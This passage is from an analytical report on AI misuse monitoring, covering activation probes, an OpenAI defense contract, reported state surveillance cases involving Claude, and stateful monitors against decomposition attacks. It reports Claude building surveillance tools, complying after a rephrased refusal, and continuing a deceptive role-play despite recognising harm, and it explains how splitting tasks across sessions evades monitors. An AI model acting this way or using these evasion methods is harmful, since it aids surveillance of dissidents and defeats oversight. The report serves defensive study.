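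The majority's reasoning could affect monitoring, although the case was not about it. A probe that blocks requests also denies the customer a function, so a state customer might find it easier to accept a probe that only sends alerts.

### OpenAI's terms for classified use

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February 2026 and published parts of it the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract itself allows use for "all lawful purposes" and bars directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

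The first version of the surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI and the department added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought personal data, Amodei's main example. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI argues that later changes in the law would not loosen these limits, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stand now.

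OpenAI named more technical checks than Anthropic had. It supplies the models only through the cloud, not on devices in the field, where they might control a weapon. It runs and updates its own classifiers, which it says will let it independently verify that nobody crosses its limits. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the department, and OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks it.

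These checks could catch an analyst who openly asks the model to track named Americans. They would be less effective when the input is a table of phone locations with the names removed. A classifier might detect from the coordinates that the phones are in Ohio, but it can't determine whether the surveillance is intentional or has a lawful foreign intelligence purpose. OpenAI did not explain who receives the alerts, whether its cleared staff can read the prompts behind them, or how long any record lasts. Without those details, it is hard to judge how much independent verification the arrangement allows.

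The department excluded Anthropic partly because the company could alter its guardrails, but at about the same time it accepted a supplier that updates its own classifiers. The appeals court said Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term. A government may therefore tolerate a provider's monitor as long as the provider accepts the government's definition of what is allowed.

### Who controls the monitor

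OpenAI kept control of its classifiers by running the model in a cloud deployment that it manages. Other arrangements give the provider less control, depending on who operates the computers and the software that runs the model.

| Arrangement | Could a probe run? | Who would receive its alerts? | Could the operator switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retention of prompts | Yes, while the model is working | The provider | No, unless the contract allows it |
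| The customer's own cloud | Yes, if whoever runs the model includes it | The provider, the cloud company or the customer | Yes, if the operator runs the model software |
| A copy on the customer's premises | Yes, if the operator allows it | The operator, unless it agrees to pass them on | Yes |

Under zero retention, a probe can still score each request before the servers discard the text, but a reviewer who later receives the alert has nothing to read. The second review, which removed nearly all the false flags in the earlier example, therefore has to be automated and finish before the servers discard the text. After that, the provider can only count an account's alerts and ask the customer about them.

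"The customer's own cloud" can mean two setups. If a cloud company runs the model as a service, the customer can send requests but cannot change the software, so a probe is about as secure as it would be on the provider's servers. If the customer rents the machines and runs the model itself, it can remove the probe or block the connection that carries the alerts. Even if the operator cannot turn off the monitor, it can ignore every alert when the alerts go to the customer's own reviewers, as in Anthropic's design.

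If the model runs on the customer's premises, the provider could ship the probe with it, since a simple probe is little more than a list of weights, but the operator could delete it. Even if the operator left the probe running, its alerts could not reach the provider from computers with no outside connection, which are common on classified networks. The provider could in principle make the model stop working unless the probe sent regular reports, but this would be the remote kill switch that the US government feared. Local models aren't limited to armies, as the Malian surveillance platform could also run on them.

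### Reporting a score without keeping the text

A probe could also report a score without anyone storing the text. The provider would receive the account number, the score and a category agreed in advance, and the servers would discard everything else. OpenAI's alerts for business customers already work much like this.

A probe can help detect misuse even when the category it recognises isn't harmful in itself. Suppose a customer's contract describes its work as cybersecurity, but a probe trained to recognise transcripts of private phone calls gives high scores to 300,000 of the customer's requests in a day. Even if each call is innocent, that volume doesn't fit the contract. Microsoft could not have learned this about Unit 8200 from storage bills, which measure only how much data a customer keeps. Probe scores could at least have given Microsoft a reason to ask questions before journalists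 did.

The privacy objection is that a score still reveals something about the content. A sudden rise in one category could show that an intelligence agency had opened an investigation, or that a law firm had taken on a fraud case. The customer also has to trust the provider not to secretly replace the probe with another, such as one that detects communications with journalists. Microsoft promised not to access customer content in investigations like the one into Unit 8200, and a customer could reasonably argue that a misuse probe breaks the spirit of that promise even if no employee reads the content.

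Supporters can reply that software has to process the text anyway to provide the service, and that billing records already show when and how much a customer uses it. The provider could publish the categories, report daily totals instead of individual scores, and let an independent auditor check that the agreed probe is the one running. This seems acceptable for most businesses, and it exposes far less than a 30-day log. The case is weaker for intelligence agencies, which may treat even a daily total as secret. Reporting only daily totals also makes the probe less useful, because investigators cannot trace a total to a particular request.

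A score alone can't prove misuse, but a provider does not always need proof. Before settling the matter, Microsoft gave the Israeli ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. A provider with a suspicious score could likewise ask the operator to show compliance, and end the service if the answer was unsatisfactory. The operator could still lie, or refuse to answer on grounds of secrecy, and the provider would have no text to check against.

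None of this depends on activations, since a text classifier could report the same kind of score. The probe's advantage here is again that it uses less compute.

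## State surveillance work done with Claude and how it was found

A provider that logs the use of a model on its own service can read every request and reply. Anthropic had this access in a series of surveillance operations that it shut down between January and July 2026. The people behind them worked for governments or sold surveillance services, and the cases involved China, Iran, West Africa and the commercial spyware market. Anthropic described them on 10 September in the same misuse report that covers Lakana 360, the Malian phone surveillance platform. The report describes prompts and documents in enough detail to show that Anthropic had the text of many conversations.

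Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases it found, not typical misuse. Outsiders can't tell how many similar operations it left out, and even Anthropic doesn't know how many it missed. Operators that never mention their employer or purpose are less likely to attract notice, so the published cases probably make operators look more careless than they usually are.

### Mali: a platform that outlived the ban

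The consultant in Bamako used Claude to do most of the engineering on Lakana 360. The platform's lowest layer collects call records, text messages and voice calls from Mali's three mobile networks. The software on top of it can recognise a person's voice after they switch SIM cards, flag people who use encryption or a VPN (a service that hides where internet traffic comes from), and infer secret meetings. It also keeps watch lists tied to particular areas and matches individuals against the national biometric registry. According to Anthropic, the customer was Mali's state intelligence service, ANSE. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and members of civil society.

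To get around Mali's court order requirement, the consultant had the check for an order removed from the component that uses a language model to write the dossiers. That component became a "national pipeline", with the check off by default and no time limit on keeping data.

This conversation included the relevant legal fact, because the consultant asked for a change that let an intelligence agency skip the court. In the earlier phone records example, the text did not show whether the phone's owner had consented. But a request to change a default from "on" to "off" looks like routine programming, so a detector that judged it without the rest of the project could easily have let it pass.

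Account data seems to have added less. Anthropic traced the work to a single subscriber and mentions no linked accounts or shared infrastructure. It calls the subscriber "likely" an independent consultant, so it apparently had not learned their role from an identity check.

Anthropic reports no refusals in this case. Claude designed the software but did not analyse the dossiers, so a detector for profiles of named people might have found nothing.

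The ban stopped the consultant's design work but not the platform, which the end user had already installed on its own premises with a local language model. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company had seen other actors move to open-source models after its safeguards or bans created too much friction.

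Banning a customer who is using a model to build a tool does much more good before the tool is finished. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. It traced the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The platform's capabilities closely matched those in a leaked S2T brochure that Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. The account was preparing more than 255 fake social media profiles, but the project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that S2T had used the later stages of its surveillance against real targets.

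### Iran: two units and 16 accounts

Anthropic banned 16 accounts that it traced to two linked units. It has high confidence that both units were associated with Iran's paramilitary domestic security forces. It calls the operation GTG-34007, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for any actor it observes abusing AI.

One unit was an organisation with seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces, which claimed to have monitored and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The other was a provincial unit based in Qom. Both entered what they collected into a central case management system called Arman. Each person's file in Arman had a tab labelled "action" and held their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts.

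The first unit gave Claude the source code of Arman's backend and had it build a web interface. It also used Claude to analyse the connections between accounts in 155,216 tweets, which produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. The Qom unit relied on Claude for engineering. It built software to unmask the users of messaging apps, match phone numbers to identities, trick people into entering their national ID details, and report Telegram accounts in bulk. Its main product was a Firefox extension disguised as a prayer times app, which a member of the unit used to harvest people's identities from major social networks.

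The operators revealed a lot in these conversations. One security organisation gave a foreign company's model the source code of its surveillance records system, and the file layout showed what the system was for. Anthropic also found evidence that the units took orders from senior Iranian officials and vetted candidates for government posts, but it does not say whether this evidence came from the conversations.

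Anthropic also does not explain how it connected the 16 accounts. The two units shared no code or staff, but both asked Claude to solve the same technical and usability problems with Arman, which is an obvious link. A provider without a log would have missed it. The accounts also violated Anthropic's policy on supported regions, so the company could ban them without judging the purpose of the surveillance. A provider could not use that reason to ban an agency in a country it serves.

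Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards did not block many of the requests for surveillance software. This is likely because the harm is explicit in a request to profile a dissident, whereas a web interface for case files could be for a hospital or a housing office. Many ordinary browser extensions also read social media pages. Arman differed in having fields for beliefs and "action", which a detector would have had to pick out from a large amount of routine code. A probe trained mostly on requests that describe harm openly might have the same weakness. In another Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but did less well when the user broke the work into smaller tasks.

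Anthropic also found a third actor in the same location as one of the units. This actor used Claude's custom skills (reusable sets of instructions) in a propaganda operation. The operation cloned the voices of three Iranian writers and prepared narratives in advance for the Supreme Leader's succession.

The Firefox extension was already in use when Anthropic banned the accounts. As in Mali, finished software could keep running without Claude, and the company does not claim that the ban disabled the extension or any of the other tools.

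### China: ten names after a refusal

The operation Anthropic calls GTG-14021 involved three accounts, which the company links to city-level police and state security bodies in China. All three were used for "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest and dissent.

The first account appears to have belonged to a municipal cyber police unit. Its operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to collect social media posts through a browser, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. One of the social media accounts the operator tracked was "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", which publishes protest footage and censored news from inside China.

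A police academy student used the second account. The student asked Claude to turn material into a weekly stability maintenance report. Claude refused, but after the student prompted it again, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for what the security services call "control". The guidance grouped people by the action to be taken against them, such as stopping them from petitioning the authorities, summoning them for a coercive "talk", or closely monitoring their movements and communications.

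The third account belonged to a local state security bureau, which had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents and civil society organisations abroad. The bureau also profiled individual activists and asked for details about where they would gather. It requested the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Other requests concerned venues for Uyghur cultural events in Turkey and screenings linked to the Oslo Freedom Forum. Anthropic considers this scouting of overseas protests the most serious part of the operation.

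A separate operation, GTG-14022, used Claude to write restricted briefings for Chinese officials. It processed 15 to 30 or more foreign articles a day. Claude scored each article for political sensitivity and rewrote it to follow terminology rules, so that "Taiwan government" became "Taiwan authorities" and "human rights violations" appeared in scare quotes. The briefings presented dissidents, ethnic minorities, diaspora communities and foreign media as threats to stability.

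Both operations left many clues in the text. The state security bureau wrote up its workflow as a manual for AI use, with a prompt telling Claude to play an intelligence analyst serving China's national security apparatus. The operator in GTG-14022 gave Claude a similar role, and some of the resulting documents recommended action that only a government could take. A role instruction is weak evidence by itself, since a novelist or a student of Chinese politics might write the same one, but access to a government surveillance database is much harder to explain innocently.

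Account data helped Anthropic connect the accounts. In two of the three GTG-14021 cases, the accounts used the same commercial VPN exit node, the server whose address Anthropic sees in place of the customer's own. Many unrelated customers can share such a server, so the match can support other evidence of a link but cannot prove one. In GTG-14022, Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that this actor was a contractor with government clients rather than a state body.

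Anthropic says its safeguards performed unevenly in GTG-14021. The student got around a correct refusal, and in another of the three cases Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. The company banned the accounts and is tracking the actors' digital signatures. The bureau still has its manual and could adapt the instructions to another model.

### What the operators told Claude, and why

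A security agency has a practical reason to tell an American company's model so much. Claude needs the official template, the approved vocabulary and some idea of the reader to write a briefing that a Chinese official will accept. An operator that conceals these gets a less useful document and has to rewrite it. Operators also sometimes volunteered more than the work required. In another Chinese operation, which compiled dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures, a user told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

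Customers can reveal less when they ask for code than when they ask for a report. A developer can request a database, a search page and a voice recognition function without saying whose voices it will recognise. This may help to explain why Claude refused open requests for profiling in Iran but built many of the tools. A monitor that relies on what customers reveal will therefore tend to be better at catching those who want reports than those who want software. The software may do more lasting damage, because customers can keep using it after they are banned.

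Where the text was this explicit, activations could have added little to what Anthropic knew about the purpose of the work. A probe on those activations might still have helped Anthropic find the conversations sooner, since it takes little enough compute to run on all traffic. That would depend on how early the revealing text appeared and how often the probe raised false alarms on ordinary government work.

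Refusals are another signal that a provider can collect without looking inside the model. The police academy student's account contained a refusal, then a reworded request on the same subject, then a list of names. A monitor could treat that sequence as more suspicious than any one of the prompts. It would also flag many harmless customers, because people often reword a request when they think a model has misunderstood them. A second reviewer could fairly easily tell misuse from harmless rewording by checking whether the new wording clarified the purpose or hid it. Anthropic does not say whether it uses refusals this way.

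An operator who lies about the work can mislead both the model and the monitor. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations after convincing Claude that the group worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and was testing defences. A monitor that read only Claude's reasoning might have concluded that the work was a security test. Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection.

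Sometimes the model notices a harm and continues anyway. In one of Anthropic's fraud cases, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played thousands of invented people. The system prompt read like one for an ordinary role-play product, and no single exchange showed that the studio was deceiving its users for money. In a small number of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character in its replies. A monitor that read the reasoning could have flagged those exchanges, even where the replies alone might have seemed normal.

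That is some of the most direct evidence in the report that a model's reasoning can reveal more than its answers, but it is limited. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages for the studio in two weeks, and Anthropic does not say how large its sample was or how many exchanges included reasoning that mentioned harm. It also does not say that the reasoning led to the discovery. Many of the accounts came through proxy networks that Anthropic often disrupts by looking for account abuse.

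### Which detector raised the alarm

Anthropic does not say what first detected the Malian, Iranian and Chinese operations described above. It says that the actors tried to get around controls designed to detect such misuse, and that it has since improved its ability to recognise their methods. That description is consistent with detection by an automated classifier, a probe, an analyst's search or an outside tip, so it does not establish whether activations played a part.

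Anthropic gives more detail about some of its other cases. It found a network of fake political posts in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about an actor who had returned to its platform. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. Reviewers could not judge the request by its content alone, because such research can also lead to vaccines. They became more concerned when they saw that a military institute would do the work, and opened a wider investigation even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange. Anthropic does not say whether that classifier uses text, activations or both.

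The chikungunya investigation started with a flagged request and traced it to the people behind it. Anthropic has also started with the customer. In one such search, it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it regards as adversarial and found about 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. This kind of search can find misuse that no classifier flagged, but the provider must already know which accounts to examine, and its staff will read a lot of legitimate research.

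Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in advanced biology, and that a provider also needs retained data and information about accounts and institutions. This reasoning applies at least as strongly to surveillance, because monitoring a dissident takes largely the same skills as journalism, market research or web development, whereas a biology classifier can be trained to recognise a fixed list of dangerous agents and techniques.

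Readers can see that the text was revealing once investigators read it, but not what led them to read it. Like WhatsApp in the NSO case, Anthropic may have good reasons for keeping its methods vague, since the groups it describes persistently tested its safeguards. It could still disclose, without helping those groups, how long each operation ran before the first alert and whether the alert came from content, account data or an outside tip. Readers could then judge which signals work.

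### What the Citizen Lab researchers recommend

Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) are researchers at Citizen Lab, the group that examined the phones in the Italian spyware case. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, they draw on Anthropic's findings to urge AI companies to act against governments that use their models to intimidate and silence critics living abroad. They want companies to treat this as a separate category from domestic surveillance and propaganda. The site anoni.net summarizes their recommendations in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026).

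The researchers credit Anthropic with stopping several operations before large-scale deployment, but note that some users got past a refusal by rephrasing. They advise companies to flag combinations of capabilities instead of relying on alarming words. Their example is an account that monitors social media, works out where people are, profiles their vulnerabilities and infers their political views. Each task has legitimate uses, but together they can indicate a system for finding and pressuring dissidents.

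One operation targeted Uyghurs in Syria, and Anthropic attributes it to a group aligned with the Chinese government. The group took messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels and used Claude to profile people who might be open to recruitment because of money trouble, separation from their families or disillusionment. The group looked especially for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could use as leverage. It then had Claude draft messages to recruits in Syrian Arabic and translate their replies as they arrived. Claude declined several requests for help with covert interrogation and with creating fake personas on a large scale, but it assisted at every stage of the campaign.

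Such a rule would still need a second review, because an election consultancy also monitors social media, estimates political views and sorts people by location. The vulnerability profiling makes the combination suspicious, but even a charity might look for people in financial trouble to help them. The rule would also need adapting for domestic cases. Lakana 360 tracked phones and inferred secret meetings, but its main source was the mobile networks rather than social media, so a detector built around exile communities might have missed it.

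Flagging combinations also requires a record of past use, because a user may monitor posts on Monday and map addresses on Thursday. A provider could keep only a tally of the capabilities each account has used, similar to the scores without text discussed in the previous section.

The second recommendation is to notify the people affected. Google and Apple already warn users targeted by state-backed attackers, and WhatsApp's notices revealed the Italian case. But an AI company usually has no relationship with the victims. The ten citizens named in the Chinese guidance may never have used Claude, and Anthropic may have known little about them beyond what was in the prompt. The researchers therefore suggest warning whole communities, in languages and formats they can understand.

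A company can contact some victims directly. During the GTG-1002 hacking investigation, Anthropic notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate. For the surveillance cases, it mentions sharing information with industry partners and authorities, but doesn't mention telling the people under surveillance. Canadian authorities could act on a warning about the Vancouver march, but warning the Chinese authorities would not help the ten citizens in China, because those authorities were the ones watching them.

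Third, the researchers want companies to preserve evidence. According to the Chinese-language edition of the summary, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), this means keeping detailed records of each incident, including the data that links it to a particular actor. Cases of digital repression that escalated to physical harm have already led to lawsuits and criminal investigations. The researchers found no evidence in Anthropic's report that the reconnaissance it describes led to physical attacks, but a victim trying to prove such a connection later would need the records.

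They acknowledge that what a company should keep depends on local law, which remains disputed. A log that expires after 30 days would usually be gone before a lawsuit began, so a provider would have to set aside the records of the accounts it bans. Under zero retention, it might have only billing and connection data to set aside.

The researchers also stress that Anthropic's report covers only what one company could see over a short period. They think OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may be encountering similar operations, but nobody can compare them without a standard form of reporting. In its summary, anoni.net said it had found no public response from any of the four companies to the recommendations as of 8 November 2026.

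Preserving evidence would create its own risk. The records of an operation like GTG-14021 include the profiles of activists and the list of people marked for "control". A company that kept these records for a future court would have to protect them for years from the security services, which would like to recover them.

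## Misuse split across sessions and accounts

In the surveillance cases, a single conversation often revealed what the operator was doing, but in other cases from the same report the evidence was spread over many conversations. One Iranian developer (GTG-30006) used free Claude accounts in 16 organisations, each with a single operator, to build malware and a phishing site aimed at people inside Iran. One component recorded what a person typed while Telegram was open. As mentioned earlier, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests in this case. Anthropic's safeguards did less well when the developer spread smaller tasks over later sessions, many of which looked like ordinary web development tasks.

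A weapons group in northern Yemen (GTG-87001) also divided its work. It was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. The group used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write the programs that steer and stabilise a vehicle in flight. It ran several copies of Claude at once, each with a job such as writing or reviewing code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all requests, and no single session showed the full purpose of the work. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation into suspected weapons development and banned its accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

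### Why the pieces look harmless

A project can be harmful even if every part of it is ordinary, because the harm may depend on how someone combines the parts. Software that holds a vehicle on course does much the same job in a survey drone as in a rocket. Almost every website has a login page. Whose logo the page carries and where it sends the password determine whether it is criminal, and the developer may choose both in a different session.

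Sometimes a single request doesn't reveal misuse, but other requests from the same account do. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau (GTG-27006) used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents. Anthropic describes these requests as "individually mundane", which made the activity particularly hard to identify. But the manager also used Claude to write briefings for a director, which openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

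Activations do not fill this gap. If a drone company and a weapons group send identical text to the same model, a probe gives both the same score. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, make this argument formally with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let H be a hidden fact, such as who will combine the answers, let T be all the text the provider has received, and let A be the activations computed from it. Then

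I(H; A) ≤ I(H; T)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Processing the text cannot add information about H that the text did not contain. The inequality describes an ideal reader, though, and real text classifiers miss things. A probe may therefore recognise a harmful fragment that a text classifier overlooked, but it cannot supply a fact from a conversation that the model never received.

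### Judging the account instead of the prompt

The alternative is stateful monitoring, which combines evidence from several conversations. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested it in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025). They needed questions that a strong model refuses and a weak, unrestricted model can't answer, because otherwise nobody would gain by dividing the work. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge to make them more harmful. They kept a question only if strong models willing to answer it agreed on the answer, safety-trained Claude models refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. Only 50 biology questions out of 4,800 candidates passed, along with some on cybersecurity.

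GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly. When a small model split each question into parts, put the parts to GPT-5 and combined the replies, the share rose to 45.3%. The researchers then improved the method, which raised it to 50.6%.

The parts were also hard to detect individually. The study measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3, a text classifier, scored 0.60 on the parts and 0.71 on jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. After training on examples of both, it scored 0.76 on the parts and 0.89 on jailbreaks. The harmless prompts in this test were parts of less harmful questions from the original test, so they were harder to tell from the harmful ones than most customer traffic would be.

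The researchers then judged simulated users instead of single prompts. Each user had sent between 10 and 400 prompts, and the system kept the 30 most suspicious for a model to assess together. Keeping the most recent prompts instead would have let a long run of ordinary work push out the evidence. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 when the larger model, Llama-3-70B, made the assessment, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the retrained Llama Guard. Assessing prompts together therefore helps much more if the reviewer can reason about how they relate to each other. Even then, false positives rose considerably when harmful prompts made up a small share of a user's traffic.

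This approach suits an operator like the consultant in Bamako, who worked alone through one subscription, but is less suited to a company with a public chatbot. The 30 most suspicious prompts in that company's account might come from 30 unrelated users, yet could look like a plot when read together. To tell the users apart, the provider would need the end-user identifiers that OpenAI recommends, but the operator supplies those, so they are little help if the operator is the suspect.

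The 2025 benchmark also assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's prompts to one account, an assumption that is more realistic when the provider checks identities. Sun and colleagues found that stateful defences weaken when the provider cannot link the accounts involved.

### How a monitor can link conversations by content

A provider can also look for conversations that resemble each other, whoever sent them. Anthropic's research tool Clio groups millions of conversation excerpts and can reveal coordinated abuse, but Brown and colleagues note that Anthropic published no figures on how well it does this. Regrouping every conversation each time a request arrives would also be too slow to stop an attack in progress.

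Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, designed a monitor that updates its groups as requests arrive:

1. A text monitor reads the new request, with the conversation so far, and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. A separate embedding model turns the same text into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists.
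3. The system compares this list with the average list of each existing group, called a cluster. The request joins the closest cluster and slightly shifts its average, or starts a new cluster if nothing is close enough.
4. Each cluster stores its most suspicious excerpts without duplicates. The system asks for a wider review if the new request has a high score of its own, or if the cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious excerpts from different sessions.
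5. A language model reads the new request alongside the cluster's most suspicious excerpts, then allows or refuses the request. Its instructions give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cluster triggers a review when its three highest scores add up to at least 1.2. Requests from three accounts with scores of 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5 might each pass alone, but together they total 1.35, so the reviewing model reads all three. The system stays fast because it compares each request with a limited number of cluster averages instead of every earlier conversation. The added delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic, and only requests that went to the reviewing model waited noticeably longer.

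To test the monitor, the researchers built their own attack, in which one model divided hacking exercises among other models that never saw the full objective. An ordinary monitor, which judges one conversation at a time, caught this attack only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. The researchers then hid the attacks in 10 or 100 times as much harmless traffic, mostly from coding agents.

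| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the attack traffic | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times the attack traffic | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 times the attack traffic | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times the attack traffic | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier, before they reached the most harmful stages. To catch 85% of attacks in the heavier traffic, it refused 4.30% of harmless conversations, while the ordinary monitor would have refused 9.01%.

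These are real improvements, but the error rates are still high for a provider. With 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 harmless conversations. Real misuse is far rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. A provider could reduce the damage by sending alerts to a second reviewer instead of refusing requests, but would lose some of the benefit of catching attacks early.

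Six people also spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that it sometimes split related work between neighbouring clusters and that old, ambiguous excerpts caused false alarms, so the researchers changed the design to address both problems. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same prompt in several sessions. The researchers say that someone who works very hard to disguise the tasks can still hide evidence and complete part of an attack.

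The method depends on the pieces resembling each other, which is likely when several accounts attack similar targets but less likely when one customer is building a surveillance platform. That customer's requests for voice recognition, SIM card tracking and biometric matching might fall into three separate clusters. The Yemeni group's flight software might instead share a cluster with the work of many legitimate drone companies. A monitor that also used account links would have a better chance of detecting both, since it could check what else each customer in a cluster was building.

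### When the whole project is in one conversation

Text monitors do much better when they can read every part of a split task. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some transcripts, a user split a harmful task into innocuous-looking requests. In others, the harmful instruction came from something the agent read, such as an email (prompt injection). Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of about 0.95 on the split tasks and 0.99 on prompt injection.

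The 0.95 is not directly comparable with the 0.60 for single parts in the 2025 benchmark, because the models and data differ. Still, it suggests that divided projects are hard to detect mainly because the record is missing, and that current models can often recognise the project when they have the record.

The monitors were much worse at judging when the harm began. Pramod and colleagues counted a first flag as well timed only if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that completed the goal. In one transcript, that window opened when the agent committed to sending a phishing email and closed when it sent the stolen data to the attacker. On the divided projects, the monitors that judged actions first flagged inside the window only 33% to 50% of the time, even with a threshold that let them flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. Most of the other first flags came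 too early, often at a preparatory step. An early flag is a problem for a system that blocks the agent, but it could help an investigator who only wants to know which account to watch.

Most of the monitors that judged actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused as soon as the harmful request appeared. A provider that adds up flags by account would therefore need to record whether the model complied. Otherwise, people whose requests were refused would build up the same history as people who got help.

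One model wrote all the agent's replies and simulated all its tools, so real transcripts may be harder to judge. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a monitor can link separate conversations.

### Whether activation scores could feed a stateful monitor

None of these three studies tests a monitor that reads activations. Pramod and colleagues explicitly exclude such monitors, and the 2026 stateful monitor computes both its scores and its embeddings from text. The 2025 benchmark comes closest. Brown and colleagues plotted activations from Llama-3-8B and found that the parts of harmful questions mostly sat among harmless questions, while jailbreaks sat closer to questions that models refuse. This is weak evidence that the parts look ordinary in the model's activations too, because the plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two and a trained probe might find a difference that the plot doesn't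 show.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's activations at every token and carries information forward from earlier tokens in the same conversation. When calibrated to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts, this small network caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor based on the model Kimi K3. Some of that lead may come from training the network on more than a million labelled chunks of agent activity. It slowed the model's output by only 0.6% in a test with 64 simultaneous users, but needed an additional graphics processor. Because it follows one conversation at a time, it could not by itself connect the Iranian developer's sessions.

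A probe of the kind that McKenzie and colleagues describe doesn't connect sessions, but its scores could go into a system that does. The probe reduces the activations for a whole text to one number between 0 and 1, the same form as the suspicion score in the first step of the stateful monitor. That step runs on every request, so using a probe that needs little computation would save the most there.

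Adding up harm scores will not reveal a project whose parts all score close to zero, however many there are. The tally of capabilities suggested in the previous section might work better. To find a platform like Lakana 360, a provider could train separate probes to recognise work on call records, voice matching and biometric registers, then investigate any account with a high total in all three.

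Probes are harder to use than text classifiers when an account uses several models. A probe is fitted to one model's activations, so the provider needs a separate probe for each model and has to check that a score of 0.6 means the same thing across them. A text classifier can score every model's output on the same scale.

The later steps need more than a score. To group requests, the system needs a description of their content. Full activations would take up a lot of space. Llama-3.3-70B, the model McKenzie and colleagues used, produces 8,192 numbers per token at each layer, so a 1,000-token conversation would take about 16 megabytes for a single layer. An average over the conversation would be a thousand times smaller and might work as an embedding, but none of these studies tried it. The final review needs the text of earlier sessions, which a provider does not have under zero retention.

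### The privacy cost of linking accounts

Stateful monitoring links people's separate activities, and most of those people have done nothing wrong. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". In one of Anthropic's weapons cases, a small team of Russia-based freelancers was building software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group and found only ordinary freelance work in eight of them, which it presumably learned by examining all nine.

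Links between sessions or accounts can also be wrong. Another account in Anthropic's report, which someone had used to draft a grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox, turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A monitor that added up suspicion by account would have treated all those customers as one person. Linking by content can also group the wrong people, because people who study an abuse write about the same things as people who commit it. Citizen Lab's analysts could easily be grouped with spyware developers.

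Stricter identity requirements would make account links more reliable, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they reduce users' access and privacy. The harm is greatest for people who have good reason to withhold their names, such as a journalist in a country whose security services want to see the provider's records.

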